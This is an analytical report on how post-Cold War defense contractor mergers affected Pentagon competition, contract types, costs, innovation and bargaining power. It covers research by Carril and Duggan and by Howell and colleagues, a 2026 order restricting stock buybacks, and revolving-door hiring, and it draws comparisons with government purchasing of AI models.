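One possible objection is that firms choose when and where to merge. Executives may have foreseen that the DoD was about to stop holding competitions in certain markets and merged to take advantage of it, in which case the mergers resulted from the expected drop in competition rather than causing it.

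The blocked 1998 deal between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman can be used to test this objection, because the two firms had picked each other for their own reasons but never merged. If the objection were right, the markets where they overlapped should have become less competitive anyway. Carril and Duggan treated the deal as if it had gone through in fiscal year 1999 and calculated how much it would have raised the HHI. This is called a *placebo test* because a merger that never happened, like a sugar pill in a drug trial, should have no effect.

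The test supports the finding on competition. Uncompetitive buying did not increase in the markets that the blocked deal would have affected, and if anything fell slightly. The evidence on contract type is much weaker. Carril and Duggan count it as support, which seems generous, because markets exposed to the blocked deal also moved away from fixed prices. The shift was roughly half as large as in markets exposed to the approved mergers, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell the two apart.

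One blocked deal might be a special case, since the government had a reason to block it, so the study also repeated the analysis with many randomly invented mergers between large contractors. Only 4 percent of these produced a result for competition as strong as that of the real mergers, compared with 7.6 percent for contract type, which makes the competition finding more robust. That finding also remained when the 97 markets were divided into 937 narrower ones, a useful check because the original "aircraft" category combined fighters, helicopters and gliders.

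The decline in bidding could have an innocent explanation. With only two possible suppliers left, an official may sensibly decide to negotiate with the better one instead of running an auction, or may have no choice because only one firm makes the product. The greater use of cost-plus contracts is most likely due to bargaining power. Firms with fewer rivals could insist that the government take the risk of cost overruns. Carril and Duggan point out that hospitals in concentrated markets similarly get insurers to accept more risk.

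### Why didn't costs go up?

In 2009 President Obama told federal agencies to cut back on uncompetitive contracts and cost-plus contracts because they risked waste. If he was right, the mergers should have cost taxpayers money. Carril and Duggan looked for the extra cost in three places.

A merger between two firms that each held 10 percent of a market was associated with a decline of about 9 percent in total spending in that market, although the estimate is barely distinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence about prices, because the records don't list quantities. If the DoD buys 80 missiles at $1.25 million each instead of 100 at $1 million, it still spends $100 million, but each missile costs 25 percent more. Falling spending could mean that mergers made weapons cheaper, or that the DoD bought fewer of them.

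They then counted how often the DoD changed or ended contracts after signing them, since renegotiation is expensive. Changes became less common in the markets that mergers affected most. Terminations also became less common there, though not reliably.

The most direct evidence comes from 194 major weapons programs, whose costs the DoD must report to Congress. Firms in one of the four mergers ran 118 of them, and other firms, such as General Dynamics and Litton, ran the remaining 76. Carril and Duggan compared how costs changed in the two groups. They estimated that a merger raised a program's total cost by 1 to 2 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yearly cost growth, adjusted for changes in quantity, was about 2 percentage points lower after a merger, also within the margin of error.

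This null result is imprecise. The standard error on total cost is between 5 and 6 percent, so the data are compatible with anything from a 9 percent fall to a 13 percent rise. A 13 percent rise would add $1.3 billion to the cost of a $10 billion program. The study is good evidence that costs did not soar, but it does little to rule out a moderate increase.

Carril and Duggan acknowledge another weakness in the comparison between programs. When two firms merge, their competitors also have one fewer rival and may be able to charge more. If prices rose in both groups, the comparison would not show it. They respond that neither group's costs jumped, which makes a general increase less likely.

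Hensel's earlier paper, *Can Industry Consolidation Lead to Greater Efficiencies?* (2010), used the same reports to Congress to track program costs after contractors merged. According to Carril and Duggan, it did not use the unaffected programs as a comparison group. Without one, a researcher could easily mistake the effects of a program's age or the decade's shrinking budgets for the effects of a merger.

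The study did not measure how well the weapons worked. A contractor with little competition might keep the price steady but cut back on field testing, so the government would pay the same for a worse weapon. The smaller number of contract changes is weak evidence against this.

Carril and Duggan favor explaining the null result by the DoD's power as the main, and sometimes the only, customer. By their figure, Lockheed Martin got about 70 percent of its revenue from the US government. A firm that dependent on one customer risks losing the next program if it overcharges on this one, so it has a reason to restrain itself even when it has no rival for the current contract. They also allow that merged firms may have become more efficient, which would have offset higher profit margins.

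They did not test either explanation, efficiency savings or buyer power, and they call for more research to separate the two. The difference matters greatly for the comparison with AI, because efficiency savings could appear in any industry, while buyer power works only on a seller that needs the buyer. An AI lab with millions of other customers has much less to fear from losing a government contract than Lockheed Martin does. If buyer power held defense costs down, this reassuring part of the defense record may not apply to AI.

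### Contracts that fail, and whether defense is unusual

Other researchers have skipped prices and looked at whether contracts go wrong. Their results disagree, sometimes on the direction of the effect.

Hunter, Sanders and Huitink (2018), in *Evaluating Consolidation and the Threat of Monopolies Within Industrial Sectors*, found that contracts in more concentrated sectors exceeded their cost ceilings more often, but that the DoD terminated them less often. Contracts with less competition showed the same pattern. *What does consolidation mean for performance?*, which covered the same questions using a large set of defense contracts, found instead that terminations were more likely where concentration was higher, and that concentration was unrelated to how often contracts exceeded their ceilings. But when a contract did exceed its ceiling, the excess was larger in concentrated markets and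 smaller where there had been more competition.

Neither study isolates the effect of mergers as Carril and Duggan did, so a third factor could explain any of these patterns. Difficult technology, for example, tends to have few makers and to run over budget. Terminations are also hard to interpret, because the government may end a contract when the supplier is failing or when something better is available. *What does consolidation mean for performance?* reports more terminations where there was more competition, contrary to its hypothesis. This would make sense if officials are more willing to cancel when they have another supplier.

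The larger overruns deserve the most weight because they fit what Carril and Duggan found about risk. Average prices would hide this risk, since a market can have normal prices in ordinary years and still leave the government badly exposed when a program goes wrong.

Hyatt (2023), in *Effective Competition and Market Concentration in the Defense Industrial Base*, used contract records from 2001 to 2022 to compare competition and concentration at the DoD with those at all other federal agencies combined. He measured concentration with the HHI and counted a competition as effective only if at least two firms made offers. He tentatively concluded that fears about competition and concentration in defense "may be largely overstated when compared to other government agencies."

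His method explains part of that result. To compare like with like, Hyatt made the comparison three times, first with all products and services, then without research contracts, and finally without any market in which one agency did more than 90 percent of the buying. As he puts it, "everyone buys pencils, but only the U.S. Air Force buys F-15s." The last version is a fair test of whether the DoD is competitive in buying products that other agencies also buy, but it leaves out the markets where losing a supplier matters most, those in which the DoD is practically the only customer. One of these is combat ships, 97 percent of which by value were for the DoD in 2017.

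The comparison also begins in 2001, after the mergers, so it cannot show what the mergers changed. Defense may match the other agencies because competition is weak in all of them. Hyatt's work still counts against the idea that the whole defense budget goes to monopolists. It doesn't contradict Carril and Duggan, who measured a change within particular markets.

### The decline in the primes' patents

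Officials and critics had complained for years that the big contractors were no longer inventive. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) found no public study showing this, so they assembled the evidence themselves in *Opening up Military Innovation*.

One study started with eight large contractors of the past two decades, including all five of today's primes, and traced every defense contractor they had bought since 1976. The group went from about 225 separate firms to six, while its combined share of defense contract dollars stayed at roughly 35 percent. Carril and Duggan report that the top five firms' share grew by almost half in the 1990s. Since the larger group's combined share was steady, much of that growth was probably existing business passing to fewer owners.

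Howell and colleagues then counted how often later patents cited the group's patents. Inventors have to cite the earlier work they build on, so citations are a rough guide to how useful an invention was to others. Because some fields produce far more citations than others, and older patents have had longer to collect them, the researchers divided each count by the average for patents of the same year and technology class. A patent with an average number of citations therefore scores 1.

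In 1976 the group's patents received 17 percent more citations from outside firms than the average patent did. By 2019 they received 60 percent fewer than average according to the paper, but 40 percent fewer according to the researchers' summary for general readers, Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*. The larger figure may be a slip, since a score of 0.6 would be 40 percent below average. The shortfall is only about 15 percent if the contractors' citations of their own and each other's patents are included. The contractors kept using each other's inventions while outside firms used them much less.

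Other measures in Howell and colleagues point the same way:

- The contractors' patents grew in number about as fast as everybody else's until the early 1990s, and more slowly after that.
- By 2019 the share of their patents in fields new to the firm was 60 percent lower than at firms of similar age and patent stock.
- In 2019 they earned $8 in profit for every dollar they spent on research, against $5.50 at comparable companies.

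The mergers may have contributed to the gap in patent numbers, which opened at about the same time, because a firm without rivals has less need to invent. But the defense budget was also falling in those years, which gave companies another reason to cut research. Falling budgets can't be the whole explanation, because the decline continued after 2001, when military spending rose again.

In the early 1990s, General Dynamics tied its executives' pay to the share price, shrank, and cut its research spending in half. It was selling businesses at the time, not buying them, so at least one prime contractor made deep research cuts without a merger, for the benefit of its shareholders.

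Howell and colleagues ran the same citation analysis on small companies that had won Air Force research contracts, and found a similar decline since the 1990s. Mergers explain this decline even less well, because the companies had to be small to qualify, so none had become a giant by buying its rivals. At least part of the trend must come from something that affected large and small defense suppliers alike. One possible cause is that the most important new technology came increasingly from commercial software and electronics companies that did little military work. Another is the growing burden of procurement rules, which kept such companies away.

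Patents are also a narrow measure of military innovation. Contractors keep some inventions secret, and a patent on a better way to hide a submarine may be valuable to the Navy even if nobody else cites it. The citation figures are good evidence that the contractors contribute less to civilian technology than they used to, but weaker evidence that the weapons got worse.

### Asking for a product or asking for ideas

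The rest of Howell and colleagues' study is about how the military asks for new technology, a possible cause unrelated to the number of suppliers.

The Small Business Innovation Research program (SBIR) gives small firms government contracts to develop new technology. The Air Force traditionally told applicants exactly what it wanted. In one competition, it asked for a way to "Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials." In 2018 it added Open competitions, in which a firm could propose anything it thought the Air Force might need. These ran alongside the older Conventional competitions under the same review process, which makes the two worth comparing.

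Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the Air Force ranked the proposals and funded them in order until the money ran out. The researchers compared firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it, a method called a *regression discontinuity design*. Comparing all winners with all losers would prove little, because better firms win more often. Firms near the cutoff should be about equally good, so differences in what happens to them afterward are a fair measure of what the award did. The scoring left little room for favoritism, since no single evaluator could decide which side of the cutoff a firm would fall on.

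The main analysis covers 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. The researchers followed them until January 2023.

| What happened to the firm later | Average for all applicants | Effect of winning an Open award | Effect of winning a Conventional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won a DoD contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | +11.4 points | –8.6 points (not significant) |
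| Raised venture capital | 9.2% | +11.8 points | –0.6 points (not significant) |
| Obtained a patent | 11.2% | +8.9 points | –8.7 points (weakly significant) |
| Obtained a highly original patent | 3.6% | +7.0 points | –1.4 points (not significant) |
| Won at least two more SBIR awards | 3.1% | –0.7 points (no effect) | +9.3 points (weakly significant) |

A contract outside SBIR is the most important of these outcomes, because the military can't put an SBIR project into use without one. Open awards made such a contract much more likely, even though they were worth only about $50,000, a third of the size of a Conventional award. Conventional awards seemed only to help firms win more Conventional awards. People in the industry disparagingly call firms that live on such awards "SBIR mills."

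The Open competitions attracted applicants who were more often based in places like Silicon Valley and more likely to have venture capital already, which alone might have explained the results. But among 507 firms that had applied to Conventional competitions before trying an Open one, winning an Open award still raised the chance of a later DoD contract by 16 percentage points. The researchers also used software to measure how varied the proposals in each Conventional competition were, as a sign of how much freedom the topic left applicants. Winning an award increased a firm's patenting more in the looser competitions than in the narrow ones.

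The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The gap between Open and Conventional awards in later DoD contracts is estimated at 20 points, but the margin of error runs from about 1 point to 39. In a larger analysis of 21,365 proposals going back to 2003, the effect of an Open award is 7 points instead of 11. The main sample includes only six Open competitions, all from the program's first two years, when novelty may have helped. A later DoD contract also may not involve the technology that won the award. One of the four researchers, Jason Rathje, works for the Air Force, although the outcomes come from contract, patent and investment records that the Air Force would find hard to skew in its favor.

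The best-known winner is Anduril, whose first federal contract was an Open award in 2019. It had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023, and in 2024 the Air Force chose it and one other company over Boeing and Lockheed Martin to build drone aircraft. Anduril was well funded and might have won this work without the Open award, but it shows that a new firm can take work from the primes in a market that looked closed.

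Open awards had larger effects among firms outside the aerospace and defense sector, which suggests that asking firms for ideas works best when the useful technology already exists in civilian form. This is much more true of AI models than of fighter jets. If that inference is right, the way the DoD writes its requests could influence how many AI suppliers it has, regardless of changes in the number of labs.

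This evidence doesn't show that mergers made the primes less inventive. The Air Force comparison held the structure of the industry constant and changed only the question officials asked. Its applicants were all small, and a start-up's short study is very different from developing a new bomber. The comparison does show that a supplier can become dependent on repeat military business, and stop producing much of wider use, without any merger. Attributing the decline to mergers would require applying Carril and Duggan's approach to patents instead of contracts, to check whether invention fell most in the technologies where the merging firms had overlapped most.

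## Who had the upper hand, the Pentagon or its contractors?

One possible reason costs stayed steady after the mergers is that contractors couldn't risk angering their main customer, which suggests the DoD had the upper hand. Yet the DoD has complained for decades about late weapons from firms it cannot replace. The DoD has the most power while firms are competing for a program, and the winner gains power over the decades of production and repair that follow.

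### One buyer and one seller

A shipyard that builds nuclear submarines would close without the Navy's orders, but the Navy can't stop ordering for long if no other yard can build them. The price therefore depends on what each side would lose if talks broke down.

Suppose a missile costs a contractor $1 million to build, and the DoD's best alternative is to pay a second firm to learn how to make it, at $1.6 million per missile. Any price between the two is better for both sides than no deal, so bargaining decides the price. The DoD gains bargaining power by keeping a second qualified supplier, which would push the price down toward $1 million. The contractor gains it by finding other customers. If the contractor could sell the missile to an allied country for $1.3 million, it would refuse anything less from the DoD.

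The DoD's reliance on a few suppliers predates the mergers, and Mullins traces it to the 1950s. She quotes Jacques Gansler, who later ran defense acquisition, as writing in 1989 that the DoD typically had "only one or two suppliers of any given weapon system." Four companies already had 97 percent of the fighter business and 99 percent of the nuclear submarine business. The mergers then removed some of the DoD's remaining alternatives.

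### Before and after the contract

The Army's purchase of medium trucks shows the buyer's power when firms compete. In 2009 the Army reopened bidding on trucks that BAE Systems was already making. According to *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security's—Not Competition's—Sake* (Clark 2022), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, BAE and its challenger Oshkosh both bid below the price the Army had been paying. Oshkosh won, reportedly with a bid 33 percent lower.

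The Army could do this because other companies make trucks. The winner of a fighter competition, by contrast, spends years acquiring special tools, training workers and learning the design's faults, while the losing firms move their engineers to other projects. The Department of Defense says it often extends a major weapons contract without a new competition because the program is too far along for competition to be economically viable.

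The DoD awarded about 54 percent of its contract dollars competitively in the ten years to 2021. For aircraft, ships, land vehicles and other major equipment, the share has historically been only 15 to 40 percent. The DoD can also report competition for about 90 percent of its contract actions, but that figure gives a small order for office furniture the same weight as a warship.

Lock-in can also happen without advanced technology. In 1982 a Northrop subsidiary won a contract to provide food, laundry, transportation and maintenance at Fort Eustis, an Army base in Virginia. Its bid was $13.9 million below the estimated cost of using government employees. But the contract was cost-plus, so the Army paid the actual cost of the work, which Mullins reports was $600,000 more than government employees would have cost. By the time the contract ended, the Army had let those employees go and could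 no longer offer to do the work itself.

### What the DoD can do to a contractor

The DoD's harshest measure is to cancel a program and demand its money back. In 1988 McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics signed a fixed-price contract to develop the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for the Navy's carriers. The plane became too heavy, fell behind schedule and went far over budget. Defense Secretary Cheney canceled it in January 1991, and the government demanded about $1.35 billion back. The companies sued, and the dispute went to the Supreme Court. It ended in 2014, when Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, and General Dynamics agreed to provide the Navy with about $400 million in aircraft and credits.

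The Navy still needed an attack aircraft, so in 1992 it hired McDonnell Douglas to develop a larger version of the F/A-18, a fighter the company already made. The government had been able to inflict a huge loss on the company, but within two years it gave the same company a replacement program.

A contractor can also lose heavily on a fixed-price contract that is never canceled. In 2011 Boeing beat the parent company of Airbus for a contract to supply the Air Force with refueling tankers, now called the KC-46. The development contract capped the government's share at $4.9 billion, and Boeing had to pay for any overrun. Boeing has lost more than $7 billion on the program. In 2019 the Air Force began accepting tankers with a faulty camera system, while withholding up to $28 million per aircraft until Boeing fixed the defects. Six years later, with the camera system still not fixed, the Air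 Force decided to buy up to 75 more KC-46s without a new competition.

The DoD had power over Boeing's profits, but it had much less power to get a working tanker on time or to switch suppliers. Large losses can also make firms less willing to bid. Boeing's executives have since said they will be much more careful about fixed-price development work.

This problem predates the post–Cold War consolidation. Mullins recounts that officials favored fixed-price contracts in the 1960s, turned against them under President Nixon and returned to them under President Reagan. In 1988, after another round of cost overruns, Congress restricted their use for all but low-risk work.

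Where there is no competition, the government relies on rules about costs and profits. Under a law dating from 1962, a contractor that negotiates a large contract without competition must generally certify its cost figures, and the government can recover money if they prove false. Auditors decide which expenses a contractor may charge. On contracts that pay costs plus a fixed fee, the law limits the fee to 10 percent of the estimated cost, or 15 percent for research. Because the limit rises with the estimate, a firm has little reason to lower it. At 10 percent, raising the estimate from $1 billion to $1.2 billion raises the maximum fee from $100 million to $120 million.

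### The 2026 order on buybacks and dividends

The most direct recent use of government power against contractors is *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (Trump 2026), an executive order signed on January 7. President Trump accused large contractors of missing deliveries while spending money on dividends and stock buybacks. The order's purpose section states that contractors may not pay dividends or buy back stock, "effective immediately," until they deliver a superior product on time and on budget.

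The procedure in the rest of the order is narrower. The Secretary must identify contractors that meet two conditions:

- They are performing badly on contracts, investing too little of their own money in capacity, giving government work too little priority or producing too slowly.
- They bought back stock or paid shareholders during the same period.

A contractor on the list may have 15 days to submit a board-approved recovery plan. If the plan is inadequate, the Secretary can use existing contract terms and the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government put its own orders first. The order also requires new contracts to ban buybacks and dividends while the contractor is underperforming, to tie executives' bonuses to delivery and production, and to let the Secretary cap their salaries. The order doesn't define underperformance, and a lawyer interviewed in Federal News Network's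 *New EO broadens what counts as defense contractor underperformance* (2026) pointed out that it doesn't explicitly require the Secretary to consider whether a delay was the contractor's fault. The government sometimes causes delays by changing its requirements or funding partway through a contract.

Investors took the threat seriously. Before signing the order, Trump attacked the industry online and singled out Raytheon, part of RTX, as the least responsive contractor. Fox Business' *Trump signs order to block defense companies from buying back stock* reports that Northrop Grumman's shares fell 5.5 percent that afternoon and Lockheed Martin's fell 4.8 percent. RTX's shares fell 2 percent but soon recovered.

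The DoD was slower to act against particular firms. Defense Daily's *DoD Completes Initial Review Of Defense Firms' Performance* reports that the department finished its first review in February but withheld the findings and postponed decisions on noncompliance. Meanwhile, it was offering the same companies more work. *五角大廈發函警告軍火商 全面清查績效不佳者* (2026), an article in Taiwan's 自由時報 that relays Wall Street Journal reporting, describes agreements with Lockheed Martin and RTX to expand munitions production and a $1 billion investment in L3Harris to speed up missile production.

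Payments to shareholders did fall. According to KSL's *Lee, Warren find common ground on limiting stock buybacks for defense companies*, two senators' staff calculated that Lockheed Martin, RTX, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics spent 36 percent less on buybacks and dividends in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The senators were promoting a bill to put the restrictions into law, so they had a reason to present the order as a success. The figure also covers only one quarter, and companies that had just been offered more munitions work needed money for factories and might have cut the payments anyway.

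A Senate proposal would go further than the order. From mid-2027, the DoD could sign contracts only with companies that agreed to stop buybacks and dividends or obtained a waiver by promising approved investments, according to Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. Good performance would not exempt a company. The proposal is part of the annual defense policy bill, and a July vote to begin debate on the bill failed, 50 to 46. Defense Daily's *Industry Groups 'Urge' Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction* reports that more than three dozen industry associations asked Congress in November to drop the provision. The midterm elections that month left the bill in doubt.

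*White House Defense Contractor Push Is About Innovation, Not Punishment*, a note by another law firm, Baker Botts, argues that the order adds little new power because the DoD could already influence contractors through contracts, budgets and regulation. It predicted that the primes would adapt instead of suing, which fits the drop in payouts.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the primes "exist at the pleasure of the United States of America" and compared them to systemically important banks. The comparison undercuts his threat, because governments cannot safely let those banks fail, which is why they supervise them closely. The order contains a similar concession, since it requires the Secretary to consider the contractor's financial condition before taking action.

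### When the government needs the seller

The 1971 loan guarantee for Lockheed is the classic case of a contractor too important to fail. Lockheed was the country's largest defense contractor and had lost heavily on the C-5 military transport. Then Rolls-Royce, which was making the engines for Lockheed's new TriStar airliner, went bankrupt. Congress agreed to guarantee up to $250 million in bank loans, and the Senate approved the measure by one vote.

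The Lockheed loan guarantee is weaker evidence of a contractor's power than it first appears. The company's immediate crisis came from a civilian airliner, and supporters argued at least as much about jobs as about weapons. The vote was too close for Lockheed to have counted on winning. The government also imposed conditions, including a ban on common-stock dividends until the guaranteed loans were repaid. Lockheed paid off the loans by 1977, and the government profited from the fees. Still, the guarantee shows that a large contractor can get help that an ordinary company in the same trouble would not.

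A firm has a more routine kind of power when it is the only maker of a part or weapon. TransDigm, which makes aircraft parts, charged the DoD many times what the materials cost. Clark recounts that a House committee summoned the company to a hearing, but TransDigm had broken no law and the government could not force it to refund the money. It later returned about $16 million voluntarily. Clark partly blames the DoD for buying only a few parts at a time, but she also thinks a competitor would have kept prices down.

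The DoD can end up with one supplier even for its most important weapons. When the Air Force set out to replace its Minuteman III nuclear missiles, Boeing withdrew from the competition, leaving only Northrop Grumman. One reported reason was that Boeing's design needed rocket motors from Orbital ATK, which Northrop Grumman had bought in 2018. Clark wrote in 2022 that having a single bidder had probably saved at least a year and hundreds of millions of dollars, though she left open whether costs would rise later.

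By July 2024, the estimated cost of the Sentinel missile had grown 81 percent to about $141 billion. By law, the DoD must cancel a program after an increase that large unless it certifies, among other things, that the program is essential and that no cheaper alternative would do. It certified Sentinel. Most of the increase came from launch sites and command facilities, so a second missile maker might not have prevented much of it. But without one, the DoD could not credibly threaten to take the work elsewhere.

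### Who owns the drawings?

Even when other firms have the skills to repair a weapon, they may lack the information. *Data rights* are the government's rights to use a contractor's technical drawings and software and to share them with others. Generally, whoever paid to develop a component gets the stronger rights.

The rule applies to each separable component, so the government's rights to a system can have gaps. Suppose taxpayers pay to develop an entire radar except for its cooling unit, which the contractor develops with its own money. The DoD can give a competing repair shop the drawings for everything but the cooling unit, and the shop may be unable to do the job without the missing drawings. Officials call this "Swiss cheese" data rights. A firm's independent research also counts as privately funded when the two sides divide the rights, even if the DoD reimbursed the firm for it.

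The F-35 shows what these gaps can cost. Lockheed Martin won the contract in 2001, and the DoD went ahead without securing all the technical data it needed to maintain the aircraft on its own. The contractor therefore still does much of the maintenance planning, repair and management of spare parts. Government auditors' latest estimate puts the lifetime cost of operating and maintaining the American fleet at about $1.6 trillion, several times the cost of buying it. In 2023, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall called the original approach "acquisition malpractice" and said it had created a perpetual monopoly.

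Missing data does not explain the whole bill, much of which pays for fuel, crews and the upkeep of an aircraft that is difficult to maintain. Buying the data at the start would also have cost money, and the DoD might never have used all of it. But the DoD can buy data most cheaply during a competition, when two bidders can try to outdo each other on data rights as well as price. After the contract is awarded, the winner can charge what it likes for the drawings or refuse to sell them.

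The DoD itself advises planning for this early. It generally can't require bidders to give up more than the standard rights, but it can score a bidder higher for offering more. It can also design a weapon with standard connections between its parts, so that another firm can replace a proprietary component without access to its internal design.

Buying commercial products makes the data problem worse, although it often brings in more bidders. Commercial items have made up more than 88 percent of new DoD awards since 2011, and their makers rarely hand over detailed designs. The same applies to AI models, which the labs develop mostly with private money and sell mainly to other customers.

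### Does the DoD know enough to bargain?

A buyer with few suppliers needs to know whether a cost estimate is padded, whether a design will work, and which drawings it will need in 20 years. The DoD needs employees who can judge these things, but it let many of them go in the 1990s. Mullins reports that the defense acquisition workforce shrank by half between 1989 and 1999. In 1995 the chairman of the House subcommittee on procurement complained that the Pentagon was full of "shoppers and buyers." That year Congress ordered a cut of 15,000 jobs and asked for a plan to cut up to a quarter of the workforce. The Navy lost most of its ship architects and engineers, and Mullins connects this loss to its later trouble buying ships on time and on budget.

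She argues that changes like this did at least as much damage as the mergers. The two also made each other worse. With fewer suppliers, the DoD could rely less on competition, so it needed better negotiators and engineers just as it was losing them.

The halving alone does not prove her case, because the DoD was buying much less in the 1990s and needed fewer people to do it. The later figures are more useful. Between 2001 and 2015, contract spending rose 43 percent while the workforce grew only 21 percent, so each employee was responsible for about 18 percent more spending, on top of any shortage left over from the 1990s.

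The A-12 doesn't fit a simple version of her argument. By Mullins's account, the workforce peaked in 1987, and the Navy signed the disastrous A-12 contract the following January, when staff were still plentiful. The F-35 fits better, since the DoD chose Lockheed Martin soon after the cuts, but letting contractors take over more of a weapon's lifetime support was also a deliberate policy at the time. Nobody has isolated the effect of the staff cuts on costs or delays, as the best study of the mergers did for mergers, so her ranking of the two causes rests on judgment.

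Clark puts more of the blame on the government's rules and the cost of entering the industry. A new submarine builder would need billions of dollars for a shipyard. Any new supplier also has to learn complicated regulations before it can sell anything, so she would expect few new competitors even if the DoD hired more experts.

Rules meant to protect competition can also cause harmful delays. In 2019 the Army received only one entry for a new infantry fighting vehicle, canceled the competition in the hope of attracting more, and lost at least two to three years. The Army also held a full competition for a vehicle based on BAE's Bradley, and BAE won anyway. Clark thinks this probably wasted one to two years, though the Army may have gotten a better offer because BAE had to compete.

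Bidding is also more expensive for outsiders. Acquisition Talk's *What's missing from analysis of competition in the defense industry?* explains that the government routinely reimburses established contractors for the cost of preparing bids, while newcomers must usually pay it themselves. If two firms each spend $5 million on a proposal, the one with existing contracts can charge much of that to the government even if it loses.

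Mullins agrees that entry is difficult, but she doubts that simpler rules will solve the problem. Congress passed major simplifications in 1994 and 1996, and the DoD still struggles to buy new technology quickly. She admits that the reforms may have been too timid. Clark's examples are good evidence that rules cause delay, but flexible rules leave more to officials' judgment, so they work better with expert staff. The DoD probably needs both flexible rules and expert staff.

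### How three newcomers got in

SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril are the strongest evidence that outsiders can break into the industry. Two of them had to sue first.

Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their rocket businesses in 2006 into United Launch Alliance (ULA), which then launched nearly all of the military's large satellites. In 2014 SpaceX sued the Air Force over a plan to buy 36 rocket cores from ULA without competition. It dropped the suit in January 2015, after the Air Force agreed to open more launches to bidding. SpaceX won its first major military launch the next year. In 2025 the Space Force assigned SpaceX 28 of 54 planned missions. ULA received 19, and Blue Origin, another newcomer, received seven.

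The DoD's count of suppliers doesn't reflect this change. Its 2022 report lists only Boeing and Lockheed Martin as makers of "expendable" launch vehicles, a term that, as Acquisition Talk points out, excludes SpaceX's reusable rockets. The report also counts the two companies separately even though they jointly own ULA, so it understates both how concentrated the market had been and how much it had opened up.

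The Army wanted a contractor to build a new system for analyzing intelligence, while Palantir argued that it already sold one. Palantir sued in 2016 under the 1994 reform law, which tells agencies to prefer commercial products as far as practicable. The judge ruled that the Army had not properly considered whether a commercial product would meet its needs, and an appeals court agreed in 2018. Palantir won a contract to supply the software the following year. Mullins's doubts about the reform seem partly right, because the law did help a newcomer, but only after a court made the Army follow it.

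Anduril, founded in 2017, entered the defense market without a lawsuit. It develops many products with investors' money and offers them to the military nearly finished, taking on a risk that prime contractors usually want the government to share. In 2023 it bought Adranos, a small maker of rocket motors, to enter a market that mergers had left with two main American suppliers. The DoD has also made entry easier through *other transactions*, agreements that avoid many of the usual procurement rules. Since 2016 the DoD has been able to move directly from a prototype to production under these agreements. Their use more than doubled between fiscal years 2019 and 2020.

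These successes do not show that entry is easy, because companies that failed or never tried are much less visible. SpaceX and Palantir had wealthy backers who could pay for a long fight with their intended customer. SpaceX also had commercial customers and a $1.6 billion NASA contract to carry cargo to the space station, so another part of the government helped create the competitor the Air Force had been reluctant to use.

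New companies have entered the oligopoly most easily where they could develop a product for other customers or with private money. The oligopoly remains strong in submarines and other weapons that need enormous factories and have one buyer, and in programs where the DoD has already chosen a design. Anduril has won work on new drone aircraft, but it cannot easily take over the F-35. Entry can also replace one dominant supplier with another. The Air Force once depended on ULA, and the Space Force now sends more than half of its most demanding missions to SpaceX.

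## What difference do people who move between government and industry make?

Many of the officials who bargain with defense contractors later work for them, and some contractors' executives take jobs at the DoD. Companies tend to win more government contracts after they hire former officials, and the government tends to pay more on those contracts. The evidence that officials commonly trade contracts for jobs is weaker. People also move between AI labs and government, but the evidence there is limited to individual cases and includes no audit.

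### Three ways a move could pay off

Suppose a colonel who manages an Air Force radar program leaves to join a company that makes radars. The company could benefit in three ways. The colonel may have favored it while managing the program, hoping it would hire him. He may persuade former colleagues to favor it. Or he may use his knowledge of how the Air Force buys radars to help the company write better proposals.

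These mechanisms should show up differently in the contract records. Favors to a future employer would raise the company's contracts before the colonel moves. Access to former colleagues would raise them afterward, mainly at his old office, and only once the law allowed him to contact it. Know-how would also raise them afterward, but from his first day and with the Navy too, since the services follow many of the same purchasing rules.

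Timing can therefore distinguish favors from access and know-how, but not access from know-how. Even for favors the test is imperfect, because a major weapon can take years to go from written requirements to a contract. An official could write the requirements to suit a future employer and leave government before that company wins the contract.

Officials do sometimes favor companies that might hire them. Darleen Druyun managed the Air Force's weapons purchases from 1993 to 2002 and helped Boeing win billions of dollars of business while negotiating for jobs there, first for her son-in-law and then for herself. *Brass Parachutes*, a 2018 investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that one deal, for refueling tankers, would have overcharged taxpayers by nearly $5.7 billion. A later review found eight more purchases involving Druyun that looked irregular.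 She pleaded guilty in 2004 and received a nine-month sentence. Her case shows that one official can do a lot of damage, but a single case can't establish how common such favors are.

### What the counts count

The best counts come from GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2008) and *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021), which both matched DoD personnel records with tax records. POGO's count relied on public information about the lobbyists, directors and senior executives of the 20 largest contractors. Senator Warren's office (2023) published a similar count.

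| Source | Date of count | Whom it counts | Employers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 2006 | Senior and acquisition officials who had left the DoD since 2001 and joined the firm in 2004–06 | 52 contractors | 2,435 people |
| GAO | 2019 | Senior and acquisition officials who had left the DoD since 2014 and joined the firm in 2017–19 | 14 contractors | 1,718 people |
| POGO | 2018 | Former officials, officers, members of Congress and senior congressional staff | Top 20 contractors | 645 instances, nearly 90% of them lobbyists |
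| Senator Warren's office | 2021 | Former officials, officers, members of Congress and senior congressional staff | Top 20 contractors | 672 instances, 91% of them lobbyists |

The steep decline and subsequent small rise in the table are artifacts of differences in what each source covered and how it counted. The second GAO audit covered about a quarter as many companies as the first. POGO counted instances instead of people, so a lobbyist who works for five contractors counts five times, and many of these lobbyists work for outside firms.

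The lobbyist percentages, including the 90 percent figure, describe only the most visible former officials, who are a minority of those who change jobs. POGO looked only for lobbyists, directors and executives, so its count would leave out a former program manager who now runs a test laboratory at Raytheon. In GAO's 2019 count, by contrast, about 94 percent of the people were former acquisition officials below the rank of general or senior executive.

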